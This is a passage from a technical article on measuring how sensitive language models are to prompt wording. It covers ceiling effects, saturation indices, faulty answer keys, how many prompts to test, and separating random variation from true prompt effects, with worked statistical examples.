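GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 percent and a worst-tail loss of 5.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but Zhang and colleagues warn of a floor effect there. The model's accuracy was so low that its instability could not have exceeded 7.4 percent. GPT-5.5's instability of 2.4 percent on SimpleQA is much stronger evidence of robustness, because its accuracy of 50 percent left plenty of room for its answers to change. Mistral Large 3's accuracy of 28.7 percent left less room, but its instability was higher, at 9.6 percent.

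Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step on MMLU-Pro raised accuracy from 78.0 to 81.2 percent and cut instability from 4.3 to 1.3 percent. The effect of a given shift in log-odds is proportional to a × (1 − a), where a is accuracy, so the higher accuracy should have reduced that effect by only about 11 percent. Instability fell by 70 percent, so most of the improvement seems to be a real gain in robustness.

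By contrast, the open model Gemma 4 12B became more accurate but also more brittle when trained to follow instructions. Its score on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, rose from 58.5 percent for the base version to 78.5 percent. Instability rose from 6.7 to 8.4 percent, though it should have fallen by roughly 30 percent if the shifts had stayed the same size. Worst-tail loss rose from 24.5 to 40.7 percent.

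### Few questions on a nearly solved benchmark can change

The S-shaped curve applies to single questions too. A rewording that lowers the log-odds by 1 cuts a 60 percent chance of success to 36 percent, but a 99.9 percent chance only to 99.7 percent. A benchmark therefore reveals prompt sensitivity mainly through questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and a nearly solved benchmark has few of these left.

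Answers to easy questions may also shift less. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant context had larger effects on questions the model was already uncertain about. The correlation was modest, at 0.21, but it was the same when they measured the changes in log-odds, so it wasn't due to uncertain answers having probabilities with more room to move.

Suppose two models each average 97 percent accuracy on 500 questions, or about 15 errors per prompt. The first fails the same 15 questions under every prompt, so its disagreement rate is zero. The second always solves 470 questions, and on each of the other 30, every prompt has an independent 50 percent chance of producing a correct answer. Its results under two prompts therefore differ on about 15 questions, a disagreement rate of 3 percent. That rate looks low even though all of the second model's errors depend on the prompt.

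When few questions flip between right and wrong across prompts, even a large improvement is hard to establish. If an older model's results flip between two prompts on 15 questions and a newer model's on 8, measured sensitivity has almost halved. But if the two models' flips are unrelated, the difference of 7 has a standard error of about 4.8 (the square root of 15 + 8), so it can easily arise by chance from the selection of questions.

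Even if switching prompts never changes whether an answer is correct in a test, it may do so on other questions. If the true rate of such flips is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no flips in 500 questions is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6 percent, or 6,000 flips per million questions. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 questions without a flip.

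The uncertainty is much greater for the errors. In the example with 97 percent accuracy, zero flips would mean that a second prompt corrected none of the 15 errors. With so few cases, the true share it would correct could still be as high as 18 percent. (The rule of three gives 20 percent because it is less exact for small numbers.) A user deciding whether to rephrase after a failure learns little from such a test.

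### Does mastery bring robustness?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically that models become robust on a task once they master it, so researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness. They ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, using 24 configurations that varied the wording, the worked examples, the randomness of the output and added noise. An example counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

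On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was between 95 and 97 percent and consistency between 81 and 94 percent. To see whether high accuracy alone explained this consistency, the researchers calculated how often all 24 answers would agree if each were independently correct with a probability equal to the model's accuracy. The result was only 33 to 54 percent, so they concluded that the models were far more robust than their accuracy implied.

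However, that baseline treats every review as equally hard. Suppose a model always classifies 94 of 100 reviews correctly and guesses on the other six. Its expected accuracy is 97 percent and its consistency is 94 percent, the highest value in the study, although its answers on the six hard reviews depend entirely on chance or on the configuration. Beating the baseline shows that unstable answers are concentrated on a few reviews, but the model may still be brittle on those.

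The optimistic conclusion is still mostly right for a company that classifies film reviews, because few answers are affected, but it is less useful for comparing models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured robustness directly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They found that gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78 percent of examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56 percent, although their accuracies differed by only one point.

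### How researchers measure saturation

Saturation usually means that the best models all score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into an index between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the best and the fifth-best model, s₁ and s₅, as fractions, and compare the gap with its estimated uncertainty:

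standard error = √[(s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

Here n is the number of questions. Statisticians would normally divide by n, but the researchers use its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

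The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on the choices in the formula. For a benchmark with 500 questions and scores of 97 and 95 percent, the index is 0.89. If the formula used the number of questions instead of its square root, the index would be 0.07. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same category on the five-category saturation scale, although the ranking of the benchmarks remained similar. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less secure than the claim that some are more saturated than others.

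A high index also doesn't mean the questions are easy. If the top scores were 42 and 40 percent instead of 97 and 95, the index would rise to 0.98, since the same two-point gap would be smaller relative to its uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can cluster at low scores and treat this as stagnation rather than a solved task. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of tasks and found that highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks reached high saturation well below the maximum score.

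*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) uses a simpler definition, calling a benchmark saturated when more than half of the tested models exceed 80 percent accuracy. This definition has a similar problem, because PSS with twelve prompts can still reach 0.35 at 80 percent accuracy. A benchmark that is useless for ranking models can therefore still be good for measuring prompt sensitivity, as long as each model is uncertain about enough of the questions.

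### Wrong answer keys among the last errors

Some of the errors that remain on a nearly solved benchmark come from faulty questions or wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave samples from fifteen popular benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete questions.

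A review of 300 GSM8K questions found faults in 27. One problem mentions ten cattle stalls and later asks about "the twenty stalls". Cleaning the set reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. The true number of faults may be higher, because the review would miss a faulty question if every model gave the answer in the key.

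Such faults can distort measured prompt sensitivity in both directions. If the key is wrong and the model always gives the right answer, the benchmark records a failure under every prompt. This adds nothing to PSS but makes the model's errors look less dependent on the prompt than they are. Suppose seven of the 15 errors in the earlier example come from wrong keys, and a second prompt corrects four of the other eight. The prompt then appears to matter for 27 percent of errors, when the true share is 50 percent. An ambiguous question can have the opposite effect. If different wordings lead the model to different reasonable readings, the benchmark counts a flip even though neither answer is a mistake.

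Cleaning a benchmark doesn't remove every failure. Most models tested by Vendrow and colleagues, all available by January 2025, misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", taking "it" to be the pen rather than the coffee. But cleaning leaves even fewer errors to study. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made only two errors on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. If it also made two under another prompt, its results under the two prompts could differ on at most four questions.

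### Harder questions

The most direct remedy is to apply the same prompt variants to questions that the model solves only some of the time. However, this measures sensitivity on a different task. If a model is sensitive to wording on graduate-level physics, we can infer little about its sensitivity on school arithmetic, especially if robustness depends on the task as much as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues believe. The questions also shouldn't be so hard that a floor effect replaces the ceiling effect.

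New questions can stay close to the original task if they are built from the few remaining failures. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. In a problem about school buses, it correctly calculated 4,422 / 6 = 737 and then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20 percent of the time. A set of such problems would still be school arithmetic, but the model's success rate would be low enough that changes in wording could raise or lower it.

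Researchers can also select borderline cases from an existing collection. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models that evaluate text, did this for several of its datasets, because answers to easy cases would almost never have changed, which would have hidden the differences between kinds of perturbation. The measured rates of change apply only to borderline cases, so they overstate how often answers change in ordinary use.

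How questions are selected can also bias a comparison between models. If a researcher keeps the questions on which an older model changed its answers most, that model will look sensitive. A newer model may look steadier only because its own fragile questions were not selected. This risk is serious because Zhang and colleagues found that the most degraded questions of different models overlapped little more than chance would predict. A fairer method would select uncertain questions separately for each model, using trials that don't enter the final measurement. But the models would then face different questions, which also limits the comparison.

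### Stronger or combined changes

Another option is to keep the easy questions and change the prompts more. Combining several harmless changes, such as new separators, a paraphrase and different capitalization, still tests prompt sensitivity as long as the correct answer stays the same. But the result isn't comparable with one from single changes, because it measures the response to a larger change. *Jagged Judges* gives a worked example with five items in which a model changed none of its judgments under a mild perturbation and 80 percent under a much stronger one.

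*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) distinguishes two desirable properties: a model should keep its answer under perturbations of zero strength and change it under strong ones. In its tests on ARC-Challenge and three other datasets, stronger perturbations generally produced more answer flips, but flip rates often exceeded 20 percent even at zero strength when the perturbation affected the input. A study that adds up all flips would count appropriate responses to new information as brittleness.

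*ReverseMath* (2026) inverts mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Several Qwen models failed some inverted problems whose originals they had solved and solved others whose originals they had failed, so the changes partly cancelled in the average. These results are useful evidence about how fragile the models' mathematical skill is, but they don't measure sensitivity to wording, because inverting a problem turns it into a different task.

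Adding a lot of meaningless text to a prompt may not simply amplify the effect of adding a little. Zhang and colleagues found that ten tokens (words or word fragments) were enough to change some results. For GPT-5.4, the changes per question with 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with the changes at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. The longest context mostly affected different questions, so extreme prompts may be a poor test of how models handle the small variations that users produce.

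### Signals other than correctness

When the answers stay correct, a researcher can measure how close they came to changing. Zhang and colleagues did this for models they ran themselves, using the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This measure detects a drop from 99.9 to 97 percent under one wording, even though the model still chooses the same option. It is a finer test of the same property, but some of the shifts it detects will never affect a user. It also requires access to the probabilities, and probability scoring can greatly exaggerate variation compared with judging the written replies, as it did for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge.

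The model's full response contains still more information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether responses to solved questions can predict how a model will do on harder ones. The study covers science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It treats a question as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year all solved it, and it uses only correct responses to such questions. In the most successful method, a language model compares responses from two models and judges which shows greater capability. The method then uses earlier models with known capabilities to convert these judgments into a prediction.

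For 16 newer models, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, while assigning every model the average capability of its predecessors gave an error of 1.37. The responses therefore contain information that the scores no longer show. When the researchers examined each field separately, the advantage was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The method also greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of five of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The error for these models, from early 2025, was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

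This approach measures capability rather than prompt sensitivity, because it compares different models instead of different wordings. A similar method could compare one model's responses to several prompt variants and look for weaker reasoning behind correct answers. Researchers would first have to show that such differences in reasoning predict failures on other questions, since two sound solutions can also look different.

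The judging model would add its own prompt sensitivity to the measurement. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the instructions for a judging model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge compares answers from two models. Overall results could stay close while individual verdicts changed. Of 496 prompts, only 162 had the same outcome under the default instructions and all seven alternatives. The study also reran the default instructions unchanged, because some verdicts would differ even then. A judge can therefore look reliable on average because its changed verdicts cancel out, which is the same problem it is meant to detect in other models.

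## How the choice and number of prompts determine the result

A sensitivity score depends on both the model and the prompts used to test it. Researchers test a sample of wordings or formats to learn how the model would behave across a larger population, such as all the ways people might ask the same question. Most studies describe their prompts but don't say which population those prompts represent. For example, Liu and Chu adopted the twelve templates by Zhuo and colleagues to make their data diverse, so it is unclear whose prompts the result applies to.

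*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines the population as all meaning-preserving changes to a dataset's prompts, each equally likely. For multiple-choice questions, it varies the instruction's wording, the order of the options, the symbols that label them and the separators between them. Equal likelihood is a convention, since nobody knows how often users choose each variant. It makes the result depend on how many variants of each kind the researchers list. With two instructions and ten separators, half of all random pairs of prompts would share an instruction, but only a tenth would share a separator.

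Measured prompt sensitivity depends on which part of the prompt is changed. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open models answer personality questionnaires in the role of a given person. They wrote five equivalent variants each of the role description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols, and tested all 625 combinations. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. A study that only paraphrases questions could therefore report much lower sensitivity than one that relabels the options, even for the same model. They acknowledge that the amount of variation they measured depends on the variants they selected.

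### Spread grows with the number of prompts

An additional prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it. If prompts are added in random order, the eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance of scoring higher or lower than all ten before it (ignoring ties). The spread grows more slowly as the sample gets larger, but it doesn't stop growing until the sample contains the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts in the population.

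For normally distributed scores, statisticians have calculated the expected spread as a multiple of the standard deviation:

| Number of prompts | Expected spread in standard deviations | Expected spread if the standard deviation is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.0 points |
| 12 | 3.3 | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 15.0 points |

If one team tests a model with 5 prompts and another tests the same model with 100, the first will on average report a spread of 7 points and the second a spread of 15. If the 100 prompts were instead used on an older model and the 5 on an equally sensitive newer one, sensitivity would seem to have halved.

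Real scores can follow this pattern closely. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used eleven wordings of every request and calculated the average gap between the best and worst wording for subsets of each size. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap was 16.3 points with two wordings, 33.6 with five and 45.5 with all eleven. The gap with eleven wordings is 2.79 times the gap with two, and the normal distribution predicts a factor of 2.81. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases sufficient because the gap levels off, but the eleventh wording still added 1.3 points.

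The number of prompts matters even more if a few possible prompts greatly reduce accuracy. Sclar and colleagues report that removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one task from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. If 2 percent of formats lowered a model's accuracy this much, a sample of 10 formats would include at least one of them 18 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 about 87 percent.

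Some measures on single questions have the same problem. Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every paraphrase. If a model independently has a 90 percent chance of answering each paraphrase of a question correctly, it gets all of them right 59 percent of the time with five paraphrases, but 28 percent with twelve. Lunardi and colleagues found that the number of distinct answers kept rising as they added paraphrases, up to their maximum of five. PSS doesn't have this flaw because it averages over pairs of prompts, and the expected disagreement of a random pair doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

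The standard deviation across prompts doesn't grow systematically with the number of prompts either. If the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of prompts minus one, its expected value is the same with 5 prompts as with 100, and adding prompts only makes the estimate more precise. But with twelve prompts and normally distributed scores, the standard deviation has a typical error of about 21 percent.

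Quantiles are another alternative to spread. The 5th percentile is the score that 5 percent of prompts fall below. If scores are normally distributed, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 3.3 standard deviations, regardless of the number of prompts. With only a dozen prompts, though, a researcher has to estimate both percentiles from little more than the best and worst scores.

### Searching for the best and worst format

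Testing hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of computation, so Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread to search for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy using less. It starts from a grammar in which a field consists of a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies only the formatting, not the words in a label, so the meaning stays the same.

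FormatSpread draws a random sample of formats from this grammar and uses half of its budget to look for the best one. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over possible accuracies. In every round, it draws one random value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest value, tests it on a small batch of new questions and updates its distribution. This way, most of the questions go to promising formats. It uses the other half to look for the worst format, picking the one with the lowest value in each round, and this search can reuse all earlier results.

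The procedure, called Thompson sampling, estimated the spread across 320 formats to within 1 point of the true value using 51,200 answers, about a sixth of the number needed to test every format on 1,000 questions. Dividing the same number of answers evenly among the formats gave an estimate within 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points in their main comparison, which used ten random formats per task. They estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points. These two medians come from different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of formats. But if scores were normally distributed, going from 10 to 320 formats would by itself raise the expected spread by almost 90 percent.

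GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and LLaMA-2-70B had one of 17.1, both over 320 formats, but the two models were scored differently. GPT-3.5's reply had to begin with the expected answer, whereas LLaMA's result depended on which option had the highest probability. Hua and colleagues showed that the scoring method can change measured sensitivity, so the two medians don't establish that GPT-3.5 was more robust.

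### Collecting paraphrases automatically

A simple grammar can generate prompt formats but not natural wordings, so Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the wordings in three ways. The model rephrased an existing instruction, described the task and then wrote new instructions in the same reply, or did the describing and the writing in separate calls. The researchers checked the results by hand and accepted 90 percent of 2,429 paraphrases for LMentry, a collection of simple language tasks, and 84 percent of 2,615 for BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult ones.

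A faulty paraphrase can change the correct answer, and a model that follows the new meaning will then appear sensitive to wording. Better models may follow the changed meaning more often, so leaving faulty paraphrases in the prompt set could hide a real improvement. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that their method works without manually checking the paraphrases. That may be true for averages over hundreds of instructions, but a single faulty instruction can determine the spread of scores.

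Their results also show that how models compare depends on how a researcher summarizes their scores across prompts. On LMentry, LLaMA-based models were about as good as models based on T5, an older family from Google, when each model got its best instruction. The LLaMA-based models scored lower on average over all instructions because they did badly on many paraphrases. Someone who can tune the prompt would do about equally well with either family, but users who write their own prompts would be better off with the T5-based models.

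### The worst wording of each request

Cao and colleagues varied each request separately because users don't usually apply one template to a thousand questions. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set of everyday ones, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tested model's response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's response was better. The researchers took the lowest and highest scores for each request across all eleven wordings, then averaged the lowest and the highest separately over the requests.

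By this method, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4 percent in the worst case, 54.9 percent in the best and 29.2 percent on average. A user would get the worst-case result only by chance, by choosing the worst wording for every question. FormatSpread applies the same format to all questions, so opposite effects on different questions cancel. The 45.5-point gap therefore can't be compared with the spreads from FormatSpread.

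Cao and colleagues also concluded that larger models aren't more robust. Llama 2's average score rose from 19.5 percent for the 7B version to 29.2 percent for the 70B version, while the standard deviation rose from 13.3 to 15.6 points. Gemma's average rose from 15.3 percent for the 2B version to 31.0 percent for the 7B version, and the standard deviation rose from 11.8 to 19.1 points. Sadrieh cites the Llama figures as evidence that prompt sensitivity doesn't disappear with scale.

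But all of these averages are well below 50 percent, where a higher average leaves more room for variation. If prompts had shifted the log-odds of every model equally, the standard deviation should have risen by about 32 percent for Llama and 65 percent for Gemma, but it rose by 17 and 62 percent. This rough calculation suggests that sensitivity stayed about the same in Gemma and may have fallen slightly in Llama. The data support the claim that sensitivity persisted, but not that it got worse.

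### Estimating the whole distribution from a few answers

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate how a model's scores are distributed over a large set of templates without testing every template on every question. Their method, PromptEval, runs only a small part of the table of questions and prompts, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often. In its simplest version it then fits a model from educational testing:

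log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the template − difficulty of the question.

A template that did well on hard questions gets a high quality value. The fitted values give a probability of success for every pair of template and question that the researchers didn't run. PromptEval combines these predictions with the observed answers to estimate each template's accuracy, then computes the median or any other quantile of those estimates. More elaborate versions also use the text of the templates, so that results from one template can inform the estimates for similar ones.

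For 100 templates on MMLU, this method estimated quantiles accurately using about as many answers as two ordinary runs with one template each. The median was the easiest to estimate. Extreme quantiles needed more answers, which is a drawback for sensitivity research because the extremes often matter most.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, the average spread was around 10 points for most models. If the scores were normally distributed, five templates would have produced a spread of less than 5 points. When the researchers averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. A template that raises scores in one subject may lower them in another, so a benchmark with many subjects will tend to make every model look less sensitive to the prompt.

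In PromptEval's formula, a template shifts the log-odds of all questions by the same amount. It therefore leaves out the interaction between template and example, which accounted for 54 percent of the variability on single examples in Sadrieh's tests of four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The formula still estimated benchmark scores well in Maia Polo and colleagues' tests, but it is unsuitable for estimating PSS or finding fragile questions.

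### How many prompts are enough

Lior and colleagues propose a method for choosing the number of prompts. A researcher first decides how far the estimate may be from the true value and how often it may fall outside that margin. Lior and colleagues suggest 1 percentage point and 10 percent of the time. Next, the researcher runs an inexpensive reference model on the benchmark with 100 randomly drawn prompts and treats the results as representative of the whole population of prompts. The researcher then draws many subsets of these prompts and finds the smallest size at which the subset results differ from the full result by more than the margin no more often than allowed. Finally, the researcher tests all models of interest on the same random sample of that size.

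If scores are normally distributed, the number of prompts needed to estimate mean accuracy this well is about 2.7 times the square of their standard deviation in points. A model with a standard deviation of 1 point needs about 3 prompts, and one with a standard deviation of 3 points needs about 24. Lior and colleagues found that the number depends on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the number a small model needs can be a safe estimate for a larger one from the same family.

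Lior and colleagues' recipe for choosing the number of prompts works for mean accuracy but not for sensitivity. It allows an error of 0.01 in both the mean and the variance across prompts, yet the largest variance they report is only 0.0051. An estimate of zero variance would therefore count as reliable for every model in their study. If scores are normally distributed, measuring the standard deviation with a typical error of 10 percent takes about 50 prompts, and a typical error of 5 percent takes about 200.

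Their tests extend the work on LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 to five leading models from 2024 and early 2025. On MMLU, four of the models had mean accuracies between 79 and 86 percent and standard deviations of at most about 1.4 points. The least accurate model averaged 75 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. Accuracy alone can't explain a fourfold difference in variation between models at 75 and 79 percent, so the least accurate model seems to have been more sensitive to these prompts, at least under this scoring method.

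### How a prompt collection can create a false trend

A set of prompts may favour one model over another even if both are tested on the same number of prompts. Language models wrote many of the paraphrases used in these tests, and they may tend to produce phrasings that other models handle well. If newer models were trained on more machine-written text, they could do better on such paraphrases without being any steadier on prompts written by people. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) even used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write paraphrases and to answer them.

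Researchers can check whether a result depends on who wrote the paraphrases by repeating the study with paraphrases from several models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) did this for a scoring method that uses paraphrased answer options. Claude wrote the original paraphrases, and versions by Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 produced similar effects, so the result didn't depend on Claude's style. But all three writers are language models, so the check can't reveal a bias they share. Researchers would need prompts written by people to detect one.

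Paraphrases may also be too easy a test. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that researchers usually select paraphrases that preserve meaning and vary the language, without looking for patterns that expose a model's weaknesses. A small effect from such paraphrases shows that the model handles ordinary variation in wording, but reveals much less about its worst-case performance.

Templates that were in a model's training data are another possible source of bias. Zhuo and colleagues published their twelve templates in 2024, and developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Mizrahi and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on instructions used in their training than on paraphrases of them. In one of Sadrieh's experiments, a training method that rewards consistent output across templates made two Llama models very consistent on the training tasks and templates,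 but the advantage disappeared on new tasks and templates. Since both changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the templates. Still, a test with only the familiar templates would have suggested a general gain in robustness.

Memorizing benchmark questions can make a model look more sensitive to prompts than it would on new questions. Navarro Carranza found that accuracy dropped on paraphrased benchmark questions and suspects that the models had partly memorized the original wording. If a newer model has memorized more of a benchmark, the gap between its accuracy on the original and paraphrased questions widens. Leaving the original wording out of the set of prompt variants reduces this problem.

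The most misleading collection would be one built to break a particular model, because prompts that harm one model often don't harm another. Cao and colleagues ranked the eleven wordings of each request for each of their seven models. Agreement among the models was 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between two models. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13 percent of requests, compared with 9 percent expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues and Maia Polo and colleagues also found little agreement between models on which templates work best.

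Suppose researchers test 100 prompts on an older model and keep the 10 on which it scores lowest. If scores are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, these prompts lower the older model's accuracy by about 5.3 points on average. A newer model that is just as sensitive, but whose scores correlate with the older model's at 0.11, would lose only about 0.6 points. It would look nine times as robust because the researchers chose the prompts using the older model's scores.

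### Comparing models fairly

Researchers should therefore test all models in a comparison on the same prompts, drawn at random from a population they describe. They should draw the sample without looking at any model's results, and preferably write new prompts that no model can have seen. If they want to compare worst cases, they need to search for each model's worst prompt separately, using the same candidate prompts and the same search budget.

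Using the same prompts for both models removes a bias, but chance still affects the result. If two models are tested on twelve prompts, and their scores are normally distributed and nearly uncorrelated, one model's standard deviation must be almost twice the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 100 prompts, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Many reported differences between models could therefore come from the particular dozen prompts in the study.

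The measured variation between prompts also depends on how the questions are sampled. In their SimpleQA test, Lior and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for each prompt. At an accuracy of around 40 percent, this sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.0002 between prompts. Four of their five models had variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003, so the choice of questions could explain nearly all of the variation that appears to come from prompts. Using the same questions for every prompt would have avoided this, although the result would still depend on which questions they chose.

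A bootstrap can account for both kinds of sampling. The researcher draws questions and prompts at random from the table, with replacement, until the new table is as large as the old one, and applies the same draw to every model. After recalculating the difference in sensitivity between two models for a thousand such tables, the researcher can see how much it varies. (If each question has its own paraphrases, the draw takes questions first and then paraphrases within each question.)

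This works reasonably well for the standard deviation and PSS, though with twelve prompts, the repeats lower PSS by about a twelfth. It works badly for spread, because twelve random draws from twelve prompts include only about eight different prompts on average and often miss the best or worst one.

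## Random variation and answer scoring mistaken for prompt sensitivity

Even when two models get the same randomly drawn prompts, each model's score can differ between prompts for three reasons. The wording may change the model's chance of answering correctly. The model may also answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice, so its scores might have differed even if the wording had stayed the same. Or both answers may be right, but the scoring program rejects one because of its form. In the animal question with numbered options, for example, a model might reply "dogs" when the program accepts only "2".

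### How one run per prompt creates false sensitivity

Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the prompt. If it answers once under each of two prompts, the chance that only the first answer is right is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, and the chance that only the second is right is the same. The disagreement rate is therefore 32 percent, although the prompt has no effect. This is the noise floor, the value a sensitivity measure has when random variation is the only cause of disagreement. With one run per prompt, a researcher can't distinguish this model from one that always gives the same answer to the same prompt but changes it when the wording changes.

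The spread in scores expected from chance alone shrinks as models improve. The table below assumes that all questions are equally hard and that no prompt has any effect. The last column gives this spread for 500 questions and twelve prompts with one run each.

| Chance of a correct answer | Disagreement rate from chance alone | Expected spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 5.8 points |
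| 90% | 18% | 4.4 points |
| 95% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.4 points |

A series of models that improved from 80 to 99 percent accuracy would therefore show a steep decline in measured sensitivity, even if prompt wording had no effect on any of them. But accuracy alone doesn't determine the noise floor, so researchers have to measure it for each model. For example, a model that always solves the same 80 of 100 questions and always fails the others has a noise floor of zero.

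Random variation differs between current models too. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in pictures, ran every model three times under each condition and found that GPT-6 Astra's results varied least and Kimi K3's varied most. Random variation also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the originality of responses, and repeated runs of the same model for 11 percent. For fluency, prompts accounted for only 4 percent and repeated runs for 34 percent. If each prompt had been run only once, most of the apparent effect of the prompt on fluency would have been chance.

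Greedy decoding doesn't always remove random variation. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies that found such variation even on hosted services that researchers expected to be deterministic.

### What repeated runs can separate

A researcher who runs every prompt at least twice can compare two kinds of disagreement: between runs of the same prompt and between runs of different prompts. If a model solves a question with probability p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under another, and the runs are independent, then

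disagreement between prompts = average disagreement between repeated runs + (p₁ − p₂)².

If the probabilities under two prompts are 90 and 70 percent, for example, repeated runs disagree 18 percent of the time under the first prompt and 42 percent under the second, or 30 percent on average. Runs under different prompts disagree 34 percent of the time. The excess of 4 percentage points corresponds to a 20-point difference between the two probabilities, because the excess is the square of the difference (0.2² = 0.04).

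The variance of correctness splits in the same way. Repeated runs divide the within-question variance into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that comes from chance. Without them, the two parts stay together, which is why single-run designs such as that of *Brittlebench* give only an upper limit for the prompt effect. Two runs per prompt are enough to estimate the average effect over many questions. For a single question they reveal very little, and even with 20 runs, an estimated success rate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 9 points. (Zhang and colleagues' correction by resampling also serves to remove chance variation.)

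Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how much this control can change the results. They gave models descriptions of 4 to 1,024 people standing in a line and asked whether one person was in front of another. In a second version of each problem, they replaced some statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", with equivalents such as "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled the order of the statements. They also sent the original version twice. Since the answer was always yes or no, two different answers meant that one was right and the other wrong.

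| Model | Disagreement, same prompt twice | Disagreement, two versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.6% | 12.1% | 8.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.0% | 27.9% | 5.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 42.7% | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 6.3% | 26.7% | 20.4 points |

Changing the prompt adds less disagreement for Qwen3.5-27B than for GPT-4.1. Qwen3.5-27B looks more than twice as sensitive if we compare only the two prompt versions, because most of its disagreement also occurs when the prompt stays the same.

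The last two rows show a false improvement. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on similar problems, Qwen3.5-9B's answers to the two versions disagreed much less often. Without repeated runs, this would have looked like a drop of more than a third in prompt sensitivity. But the random variation fell even more, and the excess disagreement that came with the rewording almost tripled. A second training run gave a similar excess of 21.9 points.

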